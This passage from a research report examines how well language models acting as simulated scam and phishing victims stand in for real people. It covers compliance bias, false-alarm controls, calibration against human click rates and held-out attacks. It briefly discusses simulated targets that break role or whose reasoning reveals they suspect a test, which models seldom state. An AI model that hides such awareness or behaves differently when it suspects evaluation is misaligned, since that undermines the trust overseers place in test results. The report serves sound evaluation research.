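The simulations in the third section produced overall rates of about 4% to 61%, almost the same range as the human trials. This is weak evidence that simulated targets are realistic, because the two sets of figures measure different things. Squire's 61% counts simulated buyers who paid, whereas most of the human figures count clicks. Yuan and colleagues' 4% to 5% comes from simulated conversations of up to ten turns, in which the victim can become suspicious at any point, while a phishing email needs only one careless click. Gressel and colleagues' human participants complied far more often than Yuan and colleagues' simulated victims, but their partners had a week to win their trust.

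The most comparable groups are Miao and colleagues' simulated office workers and the staff of the German university. Both groups received phishing emails and had a warning, and both trials counted clicks, though the simulation also counted opened attachments. The simulated workers fell for 21% to 75% of the phishing emails, depending on the setting, compared with 4% to 24% for the real employees.

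Some of that gap may be compliance bias, but the setups also differed in two ways. The simulated phishing came from coworkers' accounts, while the university's employees received theirs from outside senders. The simulated workers also processed every email. Suppose that half of the real employees never read the AI-personalised email, and that a colleague's address would have doubled the click rate among the rest. The 10.4% would then become about 42%, near the middle of the simulated range. Both adjustments are guesses, but they are not extreme, and they could account for most of the apparent bias.

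To measure the bias of a simulated scam victim directly, researchers would have to run the same attacks on people and simulated targets and count the same outcome for both. Zhou and colleagues made this kind of comparison for customer service, but none of the four human trials or the five simulations compared in the third section did so for scams.

Heiding and colleagues showed two language models the 51 emails that an AI system had written for real participants, and asked each model to rate how suspicious each email was from 0 to 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave all 51 a score of at least 50, while GPT-4o did so for only 15%. If we treat such a score as a refusal to click, the attack success rate would be 0% with Claude and 85% with GPT-4o. The people who received these emails clicked on 55% of them.

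These models were acting as fraud detectors, though, not playing recipients deciding whether to click. Claude doesn't seem to have flagged emails indiscriminately, because it flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. But those emails came from the researchers' own inboxes and took a different form from the phishing emails, so Claude might still have flagged a genuine invitation from an unknown professor.

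## Checking and correcting a simulated target

Researchers can find many of a simulated target's errors without human participants, then use a small amount of human data to correct some of the errors that remain.

### Checks on the target

Researchers can measure false alarms with benign controls. For Daniel's call to Margaret, a researcher would write honest bank calls with a similar opening and the same urgency, run them with the same persona prompt and count how many Margaret refuses. A few dozen calls are too few for a precise estimate. If she refuses 8 of 50, her underlying false alarm rate could plausibly be from 8% to 29%, which puts *k* between about 0.6 and 1.4. With 32 refusals in 200 calls, the range for *k* narrows to about 0.8–1.2.

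Researchers should repeat the controls whenever they change the prompt. Telling Margaret to be careful will lower the attack success rate and may seem to fix compliance bias, but it may also make her hang up on her real bank. Chen found a similar trade-off with simulated customers, where allowing them to lose interest made the eventual buyers too reluctant.

A crude scam that most people would refuse tests for over-compliance. For example, a caller could ask Margaret for the code without giving a name, a bank or a reason. If she often reads it out, she is too trusting. If she refuses, we learn less, because she may only have recognised a well-known scam, so the test should not resemble one.

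Researchers should count role breaks separately and report the success rate with and without them. Searching for phrases such as "as an AI" will miss some breaks, because the model doesn't always mention being an AI. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), simulated users asked a chatbot a quiz question, and the chatbot replied that it wasn't sure and asked them for the answer. Four chat models prompted to play the user tried to answer their own question in 20% to 61% of conversations. A simulated Margaret who slips into the assistant's role like this might volunteer details that Daniel never asked for.

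Researchers can also search the model's reasoning for mentions of a test. A mention is useful evidence that the model suspected one, but models seldom state such suspicions, so the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that it didn't. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, also warn that a model's explanation can leave out things that affected its answer.

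The reasoning can still expose mistakes in the set-up. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) presents a system that reads the reasoning of simulated participants to find flaws in a planned behavioural study. Its criticisms often matched problems that researchers found independently in pilots with people, even when it was doubtful that the simulated participants were realistic. If Margaret's reasoning mentions that her card number is a placeholder, the researcher should replace the number and rerun the simulation.

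The persona prompt also needs checking. Miao and colleagues told their simulated employees that the sender "might be compromised", listed "mark as phishing" first among four possible actions, and asked for any red flags. Each of these could make the target more likely to suspect phishing. Running the simulation with and without them would show how large the effect is.

Finally, researchers can repeat the run with other victim models. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, results varied by nine points across customer models. Chance probably explains only part of that spread, because repeated runs with the same model had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 points. Even if several victim models give similar results, they may share a bias.

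### Four targets to diagnose

Suppose a researcher has four models play Margaret, with 200 conversations for each kind of call. The crude scam is known to work on about 5% of people. In this invented table, the success and refusal rates exclude role breaks, and the last two columns cover Daniel's call.

| Victim model | Daniel's call succeeds | Crude scam succeeds | Honest bank calls refused | Role breaks | Reasoning mentions a test |
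|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 35% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| B | 14% | 1% | 48% | 5% | 2% |
| C | 15% | 0% | 14% | 3% | 2% |
| D | 31% | 6% | 15% | 41% | 24% |

Model A has a compliance bias, since the crude scam works on it seven times as often as on people.

The scam has almost the same success rate against models B and C, but for different reasons. B refuses nearly half of the honest calls, which gives it a *k* of about 0, so it is suspicious of callers from banks in general. C refuses far fewer honest calls but has a *d* of about 2.1 for Daniel's call, so it probably recognises the script. The researcher could test this by giving C a less familiar scam with the same goal.

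Model D looks the most human in the first three columns, but its success rate drops from 31% to 18% if role breaks count as failures. The conversations where it stayed in role may also be the ones where the fraud was least obvious. Because its reasoning mentions a test in a quarter of conversations, the researcher should remove artificial details and try again. Reporting only the 31% because it seems plausible would mean choosing the result in advance.

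### Bracketing the human rate

Researchers can also report success rates against two targets, one meant to be more trusting than people and one meant to be more suspicious. If an attack succeeds in 45% of trials against the trusting target and 12% against the suspicious one, the human rate lies between these figures, provided that the first target is in fact more trusting than people for that attack and the second more suspicious.

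Benign controls can only partly confirm this condition. If the trusting target refuses fewer honest requests than people do and the suspicious one refuses more, their values of *k* lie on either side of the human value. But the success rate also depends on *d*. In the earlier example, a common scam works on 31% of people but on only 2% of trusting targets, because they recognize it so well. It would almost never work on suspicious targets that recognize it equally well. The human rate is then far above the range between the two targets, even if the controls come out as intended.

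Both simulated rates can also be too high, for example if neither target ever stops replying in a long romance scam. A better check is to test the pair on several attacks with known human rates and count how often the human rate falls between the two simulated rates.

A pair of simulated victims that brackets the human rate is useless if the bracket is too wide. The generous and guarded marks in Inspect's con-artist game would bracket almost any human rate, because one has instructions to give its money away and the other to keep it. Results from several victim models, such as the eight in Yuan and colleagues' study, can't be treated as a bracket unless there is reason to think that at least one model is too trusting and another too suspicious.

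Even a wide bracket can support some conclusions. If an attack works on 30% of simulated targets that are known to be more suspicious than people, it is dangerous, even if its exact success rate on people is unknown.

### Claims about level, ranking and change

Whether a biased target is good enough depends on the type of claim. A claim can be about level (the share of people an attack would fool), ranking (how attackers compare), or change over time (how newer models compare with older ones from the same developer).

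To see which claims survive a constant bias, it helps to convert success rates to log-odds, or *logits*. The logit of a rate p is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of 50% is 0, the logit of 73% is about 1, and the logit of 27% is about −1. The conversion is similar to the inverse of Φ in the second section. A target has a constant bias if its errors add the same amount to every logit. In this invented example, the bias is 0.8.

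| Attacker | Success with people | Success with the simulated target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% |
| B | 25% | 43% |
| B's next version | 40% | 60% |

The simulated success rates are all wrong, but their ranking is right, and so is the finding that B's next version is more effective. Each step is 15 percentage points with people, while the simulated steps are 23 and 17 points. The differences in logits are correct.

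In practice, a simulated target's bias probably varies between attackers, so their rankings may be wrong too. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an analysis using its labels was off by roughly 30% because the errors were related to the quantity under study. Similarly, a simulated target could respond as people do in nine conversations out of ten and still produce a wrong ranking if most of its errors favoured one attacker.

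Simulated targets are least reliable for ranking attackers with similar success rates. According to Hullman and colleagues, a comparison with 156 published experiments found that models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. In a smaller study, simulations predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller ones. A simulated gap of 40 points between two attackers is therefore reasonable evidence that one is more dangerous, but a gap of 5 points is weak evidence, even with thousands of conversations.

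Claims about change over time also require the same victim model, prompt and judge every year. Keeping the same model can be difficult if it runs on a company's servers. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, but it had been retired. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model whose weights they can download and store.

A stored victim model also becomes outdated as people change. If the public learns to recognise a scam, fewer people will fall for it, but its success rate against the old model will stay the same. A fixed target can therefore show whether attackers have become more skilled, but not whether people are in more danger.

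### Calibrating against human anchors

Correcting the level of simulated success rates requires rates measured on people. In Heiding and colleagues' trial, for example, 12% of people clicked on the adapted spam and 54% on the AI-written email. A researcher might send the same two emails to simulated targets and find that 40% and 70% click (these two rates are invented).

| | Simulated rate | Logit | Human rate | Logit |
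|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 40% | −0.41 | 12% | −1.99 |
| AI-written email | 70% | 0.85 | 54% | 0.16 |

We can draw a straight line through these two points. Its slope is the difference between the human logits divided by the difference between the simulated ones, or 2.15 / 1.25, which is about 1.72. Its intercept is about −1.30, so

human logit = −1.30 + 1.72 × simulated logit

If 60% of simulated targets click on a new email, the simulated logit is 0.41. The formula gives a human logit of −0.60, or a human click rate of about 35%. A simulated rate of 80% becomes about 75%.

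A constant bias would give a slope of 1. The slope of 1.72 means that the target understates the differences between attacks, because it is much too trusting of the spam and only somewhat too trusting of the AI-written email, so subtracting the same amount from every logit would have been a mistake.

This calibration is fragile. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so no anchor is left to test it. The simulated rate of 80% is also outside the range of the anchors, where the line may not hold. Above about 86%, the formula corrects the simulated rate upwards, which implies that the target is too suspicious of the most effective attacks, but neither anchor provides evidence for that.

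The human rates are uncertain too. Carrying the trial's rough 95% intervals through the formula gives an interval of about 22% to 51% for the corrected 35%, and about 47% to 91% for the corrected 75%. These intervals assume the line is the right shape.

More anchors would help. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reports a click rate of 12.47% for 192,840 test emails that an organisation sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. With so many emails, chance hardly affects the rate. In campaigns that tracked opening, employees opened about 35% of the emails, so very roughly a third of those who opened an email clicked on it. In campaigns where employees could enter login details, about 3% did. For a simulated target that reads every message, about a third is a fairer anchor than 12%, which includes emails that were never opened.

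The same data could test whether a set of simulated personas varies as much as people do. Employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. If simulated personas that fall for one email are no more likely than the others to fall for the next, the personas in the set are probably too similar to each other.

A human trial is less useful as an anchor if the victim model has already seen it. Hullman and colleagues point out that a model that has read the materials of a published experiment will match the people in that experiment more closely than it matches people in new situations. Researchers can reduce this risk by using trials that are unpublished or that took place after the model's training data ends.

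Anchors from one group of people may also not apply to another. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, success rates with simulated customers differed from the human rates by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A line fitted to data from students may likewise give the wrong rate for pensioners.

The same judge should label the human and simulated conversations, so that its general errors largely cancel out. However, Chen notes that a judge may read short messages as resistance. Real people write many more short messages than models do, so this error would not cancel out and would make people look more resistant than they are.

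### Combining a few people with many simulations

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a small human sample with a much larger set of model predictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) as a general method that makes no assumptions about how the model works. For a scam, the formula is

estimate = H + λ × (S_all − S_shared)

H is the share of human participants who fall for the attack. Each participant also has a simulated counterpart with the same age, occupation and other traits, and S_shared is the share of these counterparts who fall for it. S_all is the share in a much larger simulated population. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the simulation counts.

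Suppose 24% of 200 people fall for an attack, compared with 50% of their simulated counterparts and 54% of another 10,000 simulated people. With a λ of 0.3, the estimate is 24 + 0.3 × (54 − 50), or 25.2%. The formula raises the estimate because the difference between the simulated rates suggests that the 200 participants happened to be slightly less gullible than the whole population. The simulated target's large compliance bias doesn't distort the estimate because it affects both simulated rates and cancels out in the subtraction.

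The simulation improves precision only if it predicts which people will fall for the attack. If r is the correlation between people's outcomes and those of their simulated counterparts, the effective sample size grows by at most a fraction r² / (1 − r²). At best, a correlation of 0.35 makes 100 people as informative as about 114, and doubling the effective sample size would require a correlation of about 0.7. A simulation with the right overall success rate would add no precision if its predictions about individuals were no better than chance.

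In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested the method on simulated participants' answers to survey questions about diet, economics and politics, though not on scams. Without correction, estimates from four ways of generating the answers were off by an average of 35% to 86%. A correction based on 100 human answers and a well-chosen λ reduced the error to between 3% and 5%.

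But the simulated answers added little precision to the human ones. They increased the effective sample size by at most 14%, and by only 1% to 7% on average. With λ fixed at 1, they reduced it by 32% to 43% on average, so the human answers alone would have given a more precise estimate. *PPI++* (2023) shows how to choose λ from the data so that the estimate is essentially never less precise than one from the human data alone. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar result for moral dilemmas, where adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size from 10,000 to at most 11,275.

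A very large number of simulated conversations can make an estimate look more precise than it is. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a method for choosing how many simulated answers to use so that the stated uncertainty remains reliable. For yes-or-no questions, that number also indicates how many real people the model can stand in for.

Prediction-powered inference also requires people to face the attack under study. It makes the estimate for that attack slightly more precise, but provides no estimate for a new attack. The calibration line provides one, but assumes that the target's errors follow the same pattern. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to measure the bias would be just as satisfied with the human data alone. For scams, they often will be. A gain of 14% would make the 22 participants in Gressel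 and colleagues' romance-baiting trial as informative as about 25. With so few people, the method's guarantees are also doubtful, since they hold only for large samples.

### Building a more realistic target

Researchers can also try to make the target behave more like a person. Simple changes to the prompt, such as the prompt for bounded rationality, have had limited success, so some researchers have used records of real conversations instead.

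*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses such records to improve a program that writes instructions for simulated customers. A language model repeatedly edits the program, and software scores each version by how human its customers seem and how much of the range of human behaviour they cover. The scores use 19 features of the customers' messages, such as length and how often the customer pushes back. Successful versions gave specific instructions, such as to answer only one of the agent's questions at a time.

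Averaged across the features, the new simulated customers' behaviour overlapped with 79% of the human distribution, compared with 56% for the standard simulated customers. Human judges took the new simulated customers for people 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the standard simulated ones. Simply asking a model to write varied personas helped much less. On retail tasks, it raised the combined score from 0.08 to 0.20, while the improved program reached 0.69.

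The 79% overlap is an average over separate features, so it could be smaller for combinations of them. More importantly, the features describe how customers communicate, and the method deliberately keeps their goals fixed. A simulated Margaret could send short, impatient messages like a real person's and still hand over the code far too often.

Naous and colleagues instead took a version of Llama 3 that had not been trained as an assistant and trained it on the users' side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, avoided answering its own quiz question in 94% of conversations. It was also much better than prompted chat models at predicting when a real user would end the conversation. It scored 64 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and premature endings, while the prompted models scored 15 or less.

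GPT-4o's success rate on maths and coding tasks was 57.4% when UserLM-8b played the user and 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. That is plausible, but the experiment had no human users for comparison. Some of the drop could come from the limitations of UserLM-8b, a small model that needed extra safeguards to reduce noise.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for this kind of training in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained assistants with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a role-playing chat model did no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons. The assistant trained with a model that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. Using a larger model as the simulated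 user helped only when that model had been trained on real messages.

A simulated target trained on messages from real users, as UserLM-8b was, might be less likely to be too trusting or too suspicious. UserLM-8b was not trained to be a helpful assistant and probably had little or no safety training, so it may be less likely to go along with a scammer or to refuse a scenario about fraud. But its training data came from people who started a conversation to get help, whereas a scam victim responds to a stranger who wants something. To train a more realistic target, researchers would need many records of real people answering scammers, including people who stopped replying, and such records are scarce.

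### Does a tuned target work on new attacks?

A simulated target that matches known human success rates may still give wrong estimates for new attacks. A researcher can usually adjust a persona prompt until the simulated click rate for one email equals the human rate, but very different targets can pass this test. In the second section, for example, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against both the suspicious target and the target that knows scam patterns, but an unfamiliar scam succeeded 16% of the time against the first and 50% against the second. Hullman and colleagues similarly argue that better prompts and extra training may bring simulated answers closer to human ones but can't guarantee valid conclusions.

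Researchers can test a tuned target on *held-out attacks*, which have known human success rates but were not used in the tuning. Hullman and colleagues describe a method in which the researcher defines a complete set of scenarios and collects human data for a random sample of them. The researcher then tunes the simulation on half of the sample and tests it on the other half. Because the sample is random, the error in the test half is a fair estimate of the error across the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios.

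For scams, the set could combine six cover stories, five requests and four channels, such as email and phone, to make 120 attacks. The researcher might try 24 of them on people, using 12 for tuning and 12 for testing. With 100 people per attack, this would take 2,400 participants. If roughly 30% of people fall for the attacks, chance alone would make even a perfect simulated target appear to miss each human rate by about four points on average, so the study could detect only large errors.

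The result would apply only to those 120 attacks. To see how the target responds to a new kind of attack, the researcher could tune it on every attack except those with one cover story, such as a charity appeal, and then test it on those. This is harder than predicting the results of a random held-out sample of attacks, and closer to what happens when criminals invent a new scam.

Attacks optimised against the simulated target need a separate test, because the optimisation searches for messages where the simulation is wrong. The best test is to try the final attack on people. Where that isn't possible, Suh and colleagues' results support testing it on a simulated target that wasn't used in the optimisation. In their study, assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the simulator trained on real users' messages, and they also failed to improve with people.
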